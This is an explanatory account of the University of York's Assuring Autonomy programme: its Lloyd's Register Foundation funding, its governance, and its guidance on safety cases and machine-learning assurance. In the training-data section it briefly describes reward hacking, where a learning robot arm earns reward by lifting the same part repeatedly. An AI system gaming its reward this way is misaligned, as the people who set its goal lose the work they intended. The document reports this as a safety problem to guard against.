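# Lloyd's Register Foundation and York's Assuring Autonomy programme: the grant, the Body of Knowledge and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy

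## Safety assurance, the Foundation and the York research group

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP) was a research programme at the University of York that ran from 2018 to 2023. It dealt with robotics and autonomous systems, which are machines and software that sense, decide and act with little or no human control. Its researchers studied how the people who build, buy or regulate such a system can show that it is safe enough to use. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that owns a ship-inspection company, shared the £12 million cost with the university, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The money paid for research at York, 26 trial projects around the world and a free online reference called the Body of Knowledge. A successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, took over in 2024, again with the Foundation's support.

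### Assurance and the safety case

Safety engineers use "assurance" in a narrow sense. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary the Programme wrote for its own use, defines it as "justified confidence in a property". A safe machine therefore lacks assurance if nobody has good grounds for believing it is safe. Trust in a dangerous machine is not assurance either, because the confidence is unjustified.

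A safety case is the usual way to supply grounds for confidence that a system is safe. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

In an invented example, a robot arm lifts metal parts onto a bench where a worker bolts them together. The obvious hazard is that the arm moves at full speed while the worker's hands are within its reach. The top claim in the safety case is that the arm is acceptably safe to work beside a person at this bench. The engineer can't test that claim directly, so she breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can settle. These might be that a laser scanner detects anyone who comes close to the bench, that the controller then slows the arm to a speed at which a blow does no lasting harm,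 and that the arm stops if the scanner fails. The engineer measures how long the arm takes to slow down with its heaviest load, looks up or commissions data on what a blow at the lower speed does to a hand, and cuts the scanner's power fifty times to see whether the arm stops.

Somebody who doubts the conclusion can now question specific points, such as whether the engineer considered the cleaner who comes in at night, or whether the test load was really the heaviest. The setting is also part of the claim. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot could work in a factory or a retirement home, where the hazards and the ways of controlling them would differ.

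A safety case is an argument to the best conclusion from the available evidence, so new evidence can always overturn it. A confidently written case may also rest on a weak argument. The standard British example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, which Charles Haddon-Cave severely criticised in an official review after a fatal fire in 2006. One remedy from York is to argue separately for how much confidence each step of the argument deserves. The university describes this approach in *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research.

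Verification and validation both contribute to the evidence. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is correct. If the specification requires the arm to slow within three tenths of a second, engineers can verify that with a stopwatch, but they also need to validate that three tenths of a second is soon enough. Both checks require a written specification of what the machine should do.

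### Why learned behaviour is harder to assure

This method can work for autonomous systems. McDermid and colleagues cite London's Docklands Light Railway as an autonomous system that works well, and similar systems have good safety records. But engineers largely control the railway's surroundings. Barriers keep people off the track, and a signalling system controls how the trains move. A car on a public road or a robot that shares a workbench with people has no such protection.

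McDermid and colleagues consider the deepest difficulty to be that the machine lacks a human's understanding of context. A person driving from York to London makes many decisions that nobody spelled out, and the designers of a driverless car have to transfer those decisions to a computer. McDermid and colleagues rank machine learning second, as a very important additional problem.

Suppose, for example, that the factory replaces the robot arm's laser scanner with a camera and a machine-learned model that detects people in the picture. Engineers train the model on thousands of labelled images, and it learns an internal rule, which nobody wrote, for telling a person from a pallet. The engineers can write the requirement "detect every person within two metres", but it does not list the patterns of light and shade that count as a person who is kneeling, half hidden behind a crate, or wearing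 a reflective jacket under a failing lamp. They therefore have no full specification to test against. A tester can count how often the model is right on a set of images, but a score of 99.9% does not show whether the misses are all people who are kneeling.

The failures also differ. A scanner usually fails because a part breaks, but a learned model can fail to detect a worker even when every component is working, and analysing the hardware part by part will not find the cause.

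A machine or its surroundings can also change after the machine enters service. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers can assess the risks once, before deployment. The University of York's case study says this assumption "was always questionable" and is clearly invalid for systems that adapt as they operate. If the maker retrains the camera's model every month on new footage, January's tests do not cover the model running in June. Many makers freeze the model before release, but the factory may still rearrange its lighting or issue new overalls. The Foundation had raised the problem of learning before the Programme existed, in its *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016). The review distinguishes machines that learn about their surroundings, for example how other road users behave, from machines that revise the logic by which they choose their next action, and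 calls for assurance of both.

How much of the old method still applies is open to argument. McDermid and colleagues take the conservative view that established principles, such as looking for any single fault that could cause an accident, still hold but need supplementing. That view is unsurprising from a group that has spent decades on safety cases. Still, most of a robot arm consists of motors, wiring and steel that fail in familiar ways, and it would be odd to discard what engineers know about those. Joining safety engineering with machine-learning practice is harder. In 2024 McDermid and colleagues still saw a gap between safety engineers and the people who build machine-learning systems, and they found that general guidelines on autonomous systems mostly lacked objective criteria for judging compliance.

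### The Foundation and its money

Lloyd's Register Foundation is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. It has no connection with the insurance business of Lloyd's of London. The Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) sets out two charitable objects. One is to secure high technical standards in design, manufacture, construction, maintenance and operation, so as to enhance the safety of life and property "at sea, on land and in the air". The other is to advance public education, in transport and in engineering and technology generally. These objects are wide enough for the trustees to fund work on hospital robots as well as ships.

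The Foundation owns all of Lloyd's Register Group, a company that inspects more than 9,000 ships a year and sells certification, advice and software to the shipping industry. The company used to serve a wider range of industries. In the 2016 review, the Foundation described customers in energy, transport, food, healthcare, car-making and manufacturing, so the company was then working in many of the industries where autonomous machines were being introduced.

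The Foundation's money comes from the company, which donates part of its profits, and from an investment portfolio. Most of the portfolio dates back to September 2012, when the company gave the new charity investments worth £206.4 million as an endowment. On 30 June 2025 the endowment was worth £320.1 million. The trustees may spend the capital but aim to preserve the real value of the original gift, and they must keep £100 million available for the company's pension scheme in case the company becomes insolvent.

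| £ million, year to 30 June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Donation from Lloyd's Register Group | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| Income from investments | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| **Total income** | **29.6** | **13.0** |
| Grant-making, including support costs | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Work the Foundation carries out itself | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Investment management | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Total spending** | **26.8** | **26.1** |

The company's donation fell by three quarters between the two years, but grant-making hardly changed. In 2025 the Foundation spent twice its income. Investment gains covered more than half of the gap, and its total funds shrank by £5.3 million. Its reserves make this possible and also let it promise money years ahead. In June 2025 it owed £32.2 million on grants it had awarded but not yet paid. A research group with a long grant is therefore fairly well protected from a poor year in the company's accounts.

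The Charity Commission's *Financial history LLOYD'S REGISTER FOUNDATION* gives gross income of £691.74 million for the same year, more than fifty times the Foundation's own total. Nearly all of that is the company's sales, which charity accounting consolidates with the parent's income. The Commission's *LLOYD'S REGISTER FOUNDATION* explains that only the profit the company distributes is available to the charity.

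The chief executive approves every grant. A committee must also approve grants above £1 million, and the full board of trustees must approve those above £2 million. Grant holders report at set stages so that the Foundation can track progress against the agreed aims. Most awards are small, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About us* lists 96 grants worth £18.6 million in 2025/26, an average of just under £200,000. The Foundation's listing for its partnership with York shows £13.9 million. Under the present rules, a single award of about that size would need the board's approval.

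### The York group

The recipient was the High Integrity Systems Engineering group, an established team in York's computer science department that studies software whose failure can injure or kill. Its leader, John McDermid, has been a professor of software engineering at York since 1987. According to the University of York's *Professor John McDermid*, he has advised Rolls-Royce, Britain's Ministry of Defence, Siemens, NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2019 he also became a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

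The group's best-known product is the Goal Structuring Notation, which presents a safety case as a diagram. Claims at the top branch down through steps of argument, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. Notes at the side give the context. The case for the robot arm would fit on a page, and missing evidence would appear as a branch that ends in nothing. Uber used the notation for the safety case of its self-driving cars. York researchers also developed the "4+1" principles for software in safety-critical systems. Four concern the software and its development, such as whether the intention behind a design is preserved as engineers divide it into parts. The fifth concerns how confident anyone can be that the other four hold.

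Some of this work went into official standards. Tim Kelly, then a professor in the group, joined the British committee on ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics and software in cars, to draft the standard's material on safety cases. McDermid was lead author of a British defence standard on safety. The university has taught a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering since 1995, and 666 people from 111 organisations took its short courses in the period covered by the 2021 assessment.

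Most of these details come from the university's own case study, which it wrote to earn a high mark in the assessment. The university also claims that the research influenced projects and products worth more than £100 billion, but that figure does not measure how much safer any of them became. The standards are better evidence because committees with members from outside York had to accept their text.

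The group had started on autonomy well before the Foundation's grant. It dates its first work on the safety of autonomous systems to the early 2000s, and in 2017 Radu Calinescu, Tim Kelly and others published a method for updating an assurance case while the software it covers adapts in operation. The University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018) on project funding presented the Programme as building on 30 years of research and training at York. The Foundation was therefore paying to enlarge and redirect existing work, and any estimate of what its money achieved has to allow for that. The tie has since become closer, and IChemE's *Professor John A McDermid OBE FREng*, a speaker's biography from a process safety conference, gives his title from January 2024 as Lloyd's Register Foundation Chair of Safety.

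### Timeline

- **October 2016.** The Foundation published its foresight review, which recommended further work on the assurance and certification of autonomous systems, among other subjects.
- **9 November 2017.** The University of York (2017) and the Foundation announced a £12 million programme on the safety of robotics and autonomous systems.
- **2018.** McDermid became director of the Programme in January. The official launch followed in York on 5 July, with industrial and academic organisations present, as the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018) on the event records.
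- **2024.** The Centre for Assuring Autonomy succeeded the Programme. The University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes it as a £10 million partnership with the Foundation.
- **2028.** The grant period ends, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, which dates the whole project from 2017 and values the grant at £13.9 million.

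## The 2016 review and the £10 million grant

### A search for white space

Lloyd's Register Foundation usually entered a new field by commissioning a "foresight review", in which experts surveyed a technology and suggested where a safety charity could be useful. A large grant usually followed. When the Foundation launched its fifth review, on robotics, in October 2016, it listed the funding that earlier ones had led to: £9 million for three nanotechnology consortia, £10 million for the Alan Turing Institute after a review of big data, and £10 million for a programme on resilience engineering with the consultancy Arup. A grant of about the same size for robotics was therefore likely.

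David Lane, director of the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, led the review. His co-authors were David Bisset of iTechnic, Rob Buckingham of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, Geoff Pegman of R U Robots and Tony Prescott of the University of Sheffield. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Invitation to contribute to the Lloyd's Register Foundation RAS Foresight Review Survey* also names two Foundation executives as members of the team: Richard Clegg, the chief executive, and Ruth Boumphrey, the director of research. The invitation lists eight starting themes, including big data, public attitudes and regulation. Machine learning did not yet have its own theme, so it probably gained priority during the discussions.

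The authors met in January 2016 to plan the work and held a two-day workshop at the Foundation's London offices on 3 and 4 March. They also put a questionnaire online for anyone to answer and credited 36 respondents in the finished review.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's review lists 28 people at the workshop, none of them from York. The 14 invited experts included a sociologist, a lawyer, an ethicist from Yale, a manager from the appliance maker Dyson, and Anthony Finkelstein, the British government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Three people came from the Foundation and six from its company, including Paul James, who managed the company's naval business in the UK and Ireland. People with defence and security jobs therefore contributed to a civilian charity's agenda, although none of the resulting priorities is military. The closest link to the military is a list of places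 to test inspection robots, which starts with naval ships.

The Foundation had asked for "white spaces", meaning subjects where its support could make a difference. Its 2018 annual review, *Curiosity, connected*, later used the phrase for areas "where other funders are not active". Robotics as a whole already had funders. Lane's team noted that the European Union was investing €700 million and that the British government had put in more than £200 million since 2014. Ten million pounds would have made little difference to work on sensors or grippers. The team judged that existing programmes already covered much of the sensing, control and planning, and that the gap was mostly in assurance.

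That judgement was plausible, but the team did not support it with figures. The review gives totals for robotics research but none for assurance research, and it does not discuss the groups already working on the problem, such as York's, which had been doing so since the early 2000s.

### Nine priorities

The review ends with nine priorities under four headings. In the review, "asset" means the expensive things that inspectors check, such as ships, pipelines and pressure vessels. The last column of the table shows which priorities Lloyd's Register Foundation put first when it looked for partners in early 2017.

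| Head | Priority | Proposal | Main focus in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and sharing | Open data standards | Common formats for the data that robots collect about assets | No |
| | Open data sets | Large collections of inspection data, including confirmed failures, for researchers to use | No |
| | Shared curation of knowledge | A platform from which any robot could fetch maintenance records and procedures | Yes |
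| Assurance and certification | Self-certification of assets | Assets that use robots to check and certify themselves while running | Yes |
| | Assurance of learning systems | Ways to certify a machine that learns during operation | Yes |
| Security and resilience | Cybersecurity | Protection against intruders, perhaps with a public hacking challenge | No |
| | Software system integrity | Affordable ways to meet standards for safety-critical software | Yes |
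| Public trust, understanding and skills | Ethical and trusted frameworks | International ethical standards, for example on "no-win" decisions | No |
| | Assured skills | Training from school to professional level, with placements in the assurance industry | No |

Much of this list concerns using robots as inspectors. A drone or a crawling robot can examine a pressure vessel more often than a person can, and nobody has to climb inside. The safety of the robot itself is a separate but related subject, because nobody can fully rely on an inspection unless someone can vouch for the robot that did it. The York programme would concentrate on assuring the safety of the robot.

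### Certifying a machine that keeps learning

According to the review, a component that keeps learning after it has been tested may learn something that undermines the measures engineers used to show that it was safe.

Lane's team explained how this could happen. Most robots draw on a fixed stock of basic actions. Sensors fill in the details, such as the position of an object to reach for, and planning software decides the order of the actions. A robot that learns could in principle rewrite an action that keeps failing. Suppose the robot arm at the factory bench often drops oily parts and teaches itself to snatch them up faster. It now drops fewer, but the engineer measured how quickly the arm slowed down when it used the old movement. Nothing limits what the arm may learn, so she can't predict how it will behave next month.

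One remedy is to freeze the machine's learning before the tests. Lane's team recognised that the robot would then lose some of its ability to adapt, which is most valuable in unfamiliar surroundings. They had no answer for a robot that meets situations nobody foresaw, and called for a more detailed investigation. They expected assurance processes for learning systems to emerge in five to ten years, between 2021 and 2026.

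Freezing a machine's learning also doesn't tell engineers what it has already learned. A frozen camera model that misses kneeling workers will go on missing them. York treated past learning and continued learning as separate problems from the start. In *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, in September 2018, Kelly asked how engineers could see enough of what a system has learned to assure its safety, and how they could reason about learning in operation. He also asked whether they could finish that reasoning before the machine starts work or would have to continue it while the machine runs. He added that safety engineers traditionally concentrate on failures, but here they also have to show that the machine is safe when it is working normally.

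The review is more definite about the popular fallback of having a person take over when the machine gets stuck. A driver who has sat idle for an hour has lost track of the road, and Lane's team cited the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009 as one case of an overloaded crew making poor decisions. They concluded that it may be safer for the machine to keep deciding, or to pause in a controlled way, even though it will sometimes fail. Handover was not among the nine priorities, but York included it in its 14 "critical barriers", the problems that could keep a safe system out of use or allow an unsafe one into use.

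### More than 80 replies and one grant

The Foundation invited expressions of interest by 28 February 2017. It said it wanted to find out which companies and research organisations were active in the priority areas, with a view to working together "in a network or programme". It also asked about other people's projects to avoid duplicating them.

Lloyd's Register Foundation received more than 80 replies. According to its *It all adds up* (2017), the Foundation held two workshops to define a programme, chose the assurance of autonomous systems as its focus and awarded York £10 million. The workshops took place in March, and the award appears in the accounts for the year ending 30 June, so the Foundation made its decision within about four months of the deadline. York's grant was 44% of the total value of the Foundation's awards that year.

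The search was open to anyone. Under the rules at the time, any application above £500,000 went to the Grants Committee and then to the trustees for a final decision. The Foundation's account of the year includes no shortlist, selection criteria or mention of another candidate to lead the programme, so it is hard to tell whether York beat a rival.

York may have been the obvious choice once the Foundation had decided to focus on assurance. Few groups could match its record on safety cases and standards, and the speed of the decision fits that explanation. Still, a comparison of full proposals would have given outsiders more reason to believe this was the best use of £10 million.

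### The terms and the four strands

The partners announced the grant on 9 November 2017. According to the University of York, the Foundation would provide £10 million and the university £2 million for an initial five years from January 2018. Clegg said that autonomous machines would have a big impact on "the sectors we serve as a charity" and that their uptake would depend on assurance and regulation. Rolls-Royce, which McDermid had advised, welcomed the news. Its marine engineering director, Kevin Daffey, wanted autonomous ships in use around the world and considered robust regulation essential to that.

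According to Kelly's slides, York's share under the contract was "circa £2M" for management and leadership, which should have left most of the Foundation's money for research, training and outside projects. York also intended other organisations to carry out significant parts of the work because, Kelly said, the Programme had neither the resources nor the expertise to do it alone. He also pointed out that autonomous systems, most clearly ships, have to operate internationally and so need a common solution across countries.

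The work had four strands:

- research on assurance and regulation in support of demonstrator projects, which used real or prototype systems;
- more fundamental research, for example on deep learning, on risks that change while a machine operates, and on safety cases that change with them;
- education and training for professionals, beginning with a study of what a master's course should cover and with awareness sessions for senior staff;
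- support for the international community working on the same problems.

All four would contribute to the Body of Knowledge or make use of it.

The outside projects started later than planned. The Foundation had expected the first demonstrators to begin in the year to June 2018, but in September York was still finalising the contracts. The initial five years eventually became six.

York's 2018 plans covered only part of the review's agenda and dealt most directly with learning systems. York made skills a full strand, although the Foundation had ranked them as a secondary interest. It planned courses for professionals, not the help for schools that Lane's team had wanted. The plans covered software integrity mainly through verification and validation, both of which were on the list of critical barriers. They reduced ethics and public trust to narrower questions, such as how a machine explains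 its decisions and what level of risk people will accept. Kelly's slides contain no strand or barrier for cybersecurity, open data standards or open data sets.

Two of the Foundation's four main interests changed more than that. Lane's team had imagined shared knowledge as a platform for robots to consult, whereas York set out to write a reference for people. Self-certification had come first in the Foundation's call, but it is missing from Kelly's list of barriers. York's work on changing safety cases overlaps with it, because a machine that can check whether its own safety argument still holds is partly certifying itself. But York's programme left out the study Lane's team had proposed of how self-certification would affect regulators and the assurance industry.

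### A funder whose company sells assurance

That gap is awkward because the Foundation's company belongs to the assurance industry. Inspectors usually visit an asset at fixed intervals, and the work is often slow, costly and dangerous. Robots built into an oil platform could check it continuously while it runs. If regulators accepted the results, the owner might need fewer visits from a firm such as Lloyd's Register Group. Lane's team called this kind of self-certification "potentially disruptive" and expected it to change how the industry does business.

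Other parts of the review pointed to new business for the company, which sells independent assurance. The review said that the public would trust complex machines only if independent organisations could vouch for them.

Lloyd's Register Foundation reported that the company supplied £44 million of its £53.8 million income in 2016/17, the year of the York award. In the same year the Foundation invested £40 million in the company's shares to pay for acquisitions, including Acoura, a food safety assurance business. Two of the Foundation's six trustees sat on the company's board, and one of them, Thomas Thune Andersen, chaired both organisations and still did in 2025.

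This closeness was deliberate. Until July 2012 Lloyd's Register was an industrial and provident society, a legal form common among co-operatives. It then became a company with the Foundation as its only shareholder, which was meant to raise more money for charity in the long run, according to the Foundation's *Annual Review 2012 2013* (2013). In 2018 Clegg called the connection the charity's "greatest attribute and differentiator" and said the company's knowledge of industry helped direct the charitable work. The company could also profit from that work. The Foundation reported that year that a Lloyd's Register business had formed a joint venture with TWI, a welding research institute, to turn research into products and services. TWI led a research centre that the Foundation was funding, and TWI's technology director had attended the robotics workshop.

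The Foundation had safeguards. Its 2017 annual review describes a "clear separation" between the charitable and the profit-making activities. The charity had 16 staff and paid the company a market rate for services such as finance, law and communications. The company's communications director was the press contact for the York announcement. Lambros Varnavides, a former shipping banker who chaired the Grants Committee, had no listed post at the company. An Advisory Council offered independent advice, and the Foundation published its grants data in a standard format. The Charity Commission's register lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest. These documents do not show how the trustees applied these rules to the York grant, or whether the two who sat on the company's board stood aside.

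English charity law requires a charity's purposes to be for the public benefit, and any private benefit must be incidental to them. A charity may own a business. The Charities (Protection and Social Investment) Act 2016 gives trustees a general power to make investments that seek both a financial and a social return. Lloyd's Register Foundation treats its company as one of these investments, so the trustees assess how far the company's own work, such as ship inspection, benefits the public, as well as how much money it brings in.

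Their 2025 report also states that the board considers the company's commercial and reputational interests in its activities, to avoid harming the company's customers, employees and suppliers. This may be ordinary care for a valuable holding, but it would also give the board a reason to hesitate over a grant that threatened the company's main business.

There is no sign that the company used the York grant to serve its own interests. The Foundation published the warning about self-certification and then put the subject at the top of its call, which suggests it was not trying to hide the problem. York's expertise is a simpler explanation than company influence for the programme's emphasis on safety cases. The Body of Knowledge is free, so the company's competitors can use it as well.

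A subtler bias could have affected the choice of subject. Nearly a third of the people at the workshop worked for an assurance company or the charity that owns it, and such people are likely to notice gaps in assurance. The open call provided some check, since more than 80 respondents thought the Foundation's priorities were worth responding to, but people hoping for a grant rarely tell the funder that it has picked the wrong topic.

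## The Body of Knowledge, 2018 to 2020

### A wiki instead of a framework

The Body of Knowledge was a website of practical guidance on how to show that an autonomous system is safe and how to get it approved. York built this part of the Programme for people who might never deal with the university directly. In an introduction dated June 2018, York described it as a curated "trustworthy wiki" for eleven kinds of user, including developers, regulators, insurers and the public.

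York kept control of the Body of Knowledge's text, whereas any reader can rewrite a page on an ordinary wiki. Open editing would be a poor way to publish safety advice, such as how to keep a robot arm away from someone's hands. When the first guidance came out in 2020, the team asked outsiders to email if they wanted to contribute, according to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020).

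The website has eleven kinds of user, and a single text can hardly answer all their questions. A factory engineer wants to know how many pictures of kneeling workers her camera model needs. A safety inspector wants to know what evidence to ask for and when to refuse permission, and an insurer wants to know how likely a claim is.

The first programme documents had promised a "framework" instead. The word suggests a complete method, and in 2018 nobody had one. Kelly acknowledged that September that many of the technical problems were ill-structured and had no known solution. He also described the Programme as working "bottom up", with a strong focus on its demonstrators. These are probably the reasons for the change. The editors of a wiki can publish the first useful page while others are still blank, and they can add whatever a project discovers. But a wiki can grow for years without becoming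 a complete method.

### Sense, understand, decide, act

York organised the subject around a simple model of an autonomous system. The system senses its surroundings, works out what is there, decides what to do and does it. York called the model SUDA, for sense, understand, decide and act.

At the factory bench, the camera takes a picture (sense) and the learned model detects a worker in it (understand). The controller then selects a lower speed (decide) and the motors slow the arm (act). If the arm hits the worker, the fault could lie in any of the four steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A dirty lens, a model that misses kneeling people and a worn brake each call for a different test.

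The model closely resembles the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. According to HCSS's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025), Boyd developed it in the 1970s from his work on air combat. It became one of the most cited ideas in military thought. York seems to have adapted it, since two of the four words are the same and Kelly's slides also call SUDA a "loop". But this is not certain, because the slides do not mention Boyd and roboticists had long used a similar sequence, "sense, plan, act".

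York needed a way to divide a machine into parts so that engineers could write requirements for each one, whereas Boyd's loop describes how a pilot fights. The division also helped them locate the machine learning. In his January talk *Assuring Autonomy*, McDermid (2020) showed learned and traditional software side by side in both the understanding and the deciding steps. A safety case may therefore have to cover both a learned model that recognises people and a hand-written rule that slows the arm.

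SUDA remained in use after the Programme ended. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses it to describe systems in which learned models help perceive the world and make decisions.

### Fourteen critical barriers

The second organising idea was the critical barrier, or C-BAR. The two main risks are that a safe system stays out of use and that an unsafe one goes into use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* also lists slow adoption of safe technology, a lack of progress in a particular domain, and a backlash after accidents. Slow adoption and a lack of progress are milder forms of the first main risk. A backlash connects the two main risks, because accidents with an unsafe system can turn the public against safe ones.

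Safety engineers worry mostly about unsafe machines being used, and do not usually count the failure to use a machine as a harm. For example, if the robot arm would spare workers from lifting heavy parts that injure their backs, but the engineer cannot prove that the camera model works, the injuries continue and no accident report will connect them with the missing proof. The definition also gave York a reason to work on regulation, since a regulator without good criteria can approve an unsafe machine or block a safe one.

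A barrier depends on the system. Handover from machine to person is a problem for a car with a driver in the seat, but not for a shuttle that has no steering wheel. In September 2018 Kelly listed 14 barriers, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **The machine's behaviour:** adaptation, bounding behaviour, and training and testing AI.
- **Its dealings with people:** explanations, handover and human-robot interaction.
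- **Evidence:** verification, validation, monitoring and the role of simulation.
- **The wider setting:** cross-domain usage, systems of systems (several independent systems working together), risk acceptance, and the investigation of incidents and accidents.

The barriers differ greatly. Verification is a routine part of engineering that machine learning has made harder. Risk acceptance is partly a political question, because a town cannot determine by measurement how many deaths from driverless cars it should tolerate, even if total road deaths fall.

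York also planned to sort the content into problems, principles and practices. For example, the risk that a camera model misses kneeling workers is a problem. The rule that the training pictures should represent everyone who may come near the arm is a principle, and a procedure for collecting and checking those pictures is a practice. Sorting the content this way helps to show how mature a topic is, because a topic with many problems and no practices needs research, while one with well-tested practices is ready for a standard.

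### Four areas

York published an outline of the scope in April 2019 and the full structure in July. The structure followed the order in which an engineer might work and had four areas:

1. defining the required behaviour;
2. implementing a system that provides it;
3. understanding and controlling deviations from it;
4. gaining approval to operate.

Each area branched into numbered entries, up to four levels deep. Each entry set an assurance objective, something the developer needs to show, and had room for guidance on how to show it.

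The first area covers what the machine should do and where. For the robot arm, the engineer would identify the hazards, describe the factory and the situations that can arise there, and consider how people will behave around the arm. She would also ask whether an intruder on the factory's network could make the arm unsafe. York included cybersecurity's effect on safety in this area, although cybersecurity was not on Kelly's list of barriers.

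Describing a machine's surroundings is difficult. McDermid contrasted an uncertain "open world", which is hard to assure, with a "closed world", which has firm boundaries and is relatively easy to assure. As a compromise he proposed a "defined world", in which engineers limit the conditions under which the machine may operate. Carmakers call these conditions the operational design domain. The developer has to show that the car drives safely within the domain, detects when it is leaving, preferably in advance, and behaves safely once outside. A driverless car approved only for dry weather, for example, would need to detect the first drops of rain and find somewhere to stop. McDermid warned that these claims are not independent. Rain may take the car outside its domain and also blur the cameras it needs to detect the change.

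The second area covers building the machine, including requirements for each SUDA step, machine learning, simulation, links with other systems, changes during operation and explaining decisions. The third covers what happens when the machine does not behave as required, and how to limit the damage.

Separating the first two areas from the third addresses a weakness in older standards. McDermid pointed out that the car standard ISO 26262 covered only the effects of failures. Its newer companion on the "safety of the intended function" covers whether a function such as lane keeping is safe in itself. A lane-keeping system with no faulty components may still follow old road markings into a barrier at roadworks. Under York's structure, engineers should catch that problem while defining the required behaviour, before they look for faults.

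The fourth area covers finding the rules that apply, understanding what they require and obtaining permission. It most directly concerns regulators, and McDermid called regulation "a major focus" for the Programme.

### Machine learning as a worked entry

Entry 2.3, for example, covers implementing requirements with machine learning in three parts: the training data, the learning process and the verification of the finished model. In January 2020 McDermid still saw no structured way to verify learned functions and no commonly agreed way to argue that they were safe, so York could add something new on this subject.

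The main guidance came from Rob Ashmore of Dstl, the research agency of the UK Ministry of Defence, and from Calinescu and Colin Paterson of York. They based it on their long survey of existing methods, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019). Their central point was that assuring a learned model requires evidence about the whole process that produced it, not just the finished product.

*2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, divides that process into four stages, in which developers manage the data, train a model, verify it and deploy it. If a trained model performs poorly, the developers return to the data. If it fails verification, they return to the data or the training.

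#### Sufficiency of the training data

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* sets the objective that training data should represent the machine's operating environment and scenarios well enough for the model to meet its safety requirements. It explains that training can fall short if the data leave out situations the machine will meet, or if the model fits the training examples so closely that it does much worse on new ones.

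*2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, divides the work of preparing data into four activities. Developers collect samples and preprocess each one, for example by resizing a picture and labelling the people in it. They may augment the set by making several new samples from an existing one, which helps when real samples are costly or dangerous to collect. They also analyse the data to find what is missing. They should finish with one set for training and a separate one for verification, which an independent team can use.

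The data should have four properties:

- **Relevant.** The data should match the place where the machine will work. A set containing only German road signs is not relevant to a car for British roads.
- **Complete.** It should contain suitable combinations of features. If every picture of a kneeling worker has the same grey floor behind it, the camera model may learn to detect the floor.
- **Balanced.** The classes should have suitable numbers of samples. With 50,000 pictures of an empty bench and 200 of people, a model could score well by never detecting anyone.
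- **Accurate.** Sensors, labels and the software that processes the data should not introduce errors.

An analyst can check the balance of a data set by counting what is in it, but to judge its completeness she has to compare it with the factory. That is much harder, partly because conditions can combine in so many ways. If posture, lighting, clothing and obstruction can each take ten values, there are 10,000 combinations, and most of them will be rare. She has to decide which ones matter, and she may not think of one that later causes an accident.

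The objective's page also included "reward hacking", citing *Concrete problems in AI safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. A machine that learns by trial and error may find a way to earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a robot arm rewarded each time it lifts a part off the floor might learn to lift the same part repeatedly. The fuller guidance on training data does not cover reward hacking.

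#### Sufficiency of the learning process

The next objective is that the approach to learning should suit the safety requirements. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process* mentions the developers' choice of model and settings, the choice between learning before and during operation, and the uncertainty in a model's outputs.

*2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, describes how developers in this stage choose a type of model and then adjust its internal numbers to make its errors on the training data as small as possible. Developers also choose the settings of the training procedure, called hyperparameters. Ashmore and his co-authors found no clear consensus on how to choose them, and trial and error was one of the usual methods. Developers may also start from a model trained for another purpose, which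 can save weeks of computing.

Machine-learning developers set some data aside during training and use it to check the model repeatedly, which they call "validation". Safety engineers use the same word for checking that the specification is right, so the two could agree that a model has "passed validation" and mean different things. The guidance on 2.3 has a note explaining the difference. The double meaning is a small example of the gap between the two professions that McDermid and colleagues still saw in 2024.

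The resulting model should perform well, cope with inputs unlike its training data, be reusable, and provide some means of analysing its output. Reuse is an odd inclusion because it saves money but does not make a model safer, and a developer who reuses a model inherits any mistakes in its original training. The other three properties directly affect safety. If the model falls short, the developers write a report on where it did so, which helps them decide what data to collect next, such as more pictures of people in dark overalls.

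#### Verification of the learned model

Finally, the developer must show that the model meets its safety requirements. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* calls for sufficient confidence throughout operation, with evidence for every defined scenario. The test data must not overlap with the training data, since a model can do well on pictures from its training without learning anything useful.

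In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson first turn the requirements into tests and mathematical properties. "Detect every person within two metres" might become a set of pictures with known distances and a rule that small changes in brightness must not stop the model from detecting a person. Whoever does this needs to know both the factory and the weaknesses of learned models. The verifiers then run the tests and, where they can, prove the properties. A failed proof is also useful because it usually produces a counterexample that the developers can study.

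The results should cover all the requirements and operating conditions, make sense to the people who use them, and be meaningful in the real setting. For a driverless car, Ashmore and his co-authors consider robustness to changes in image contrast less meaningful than robustness to changes in the weather. This is good advice but hard to follow, because a computer can't vary fog as freely as it can vary contrast.

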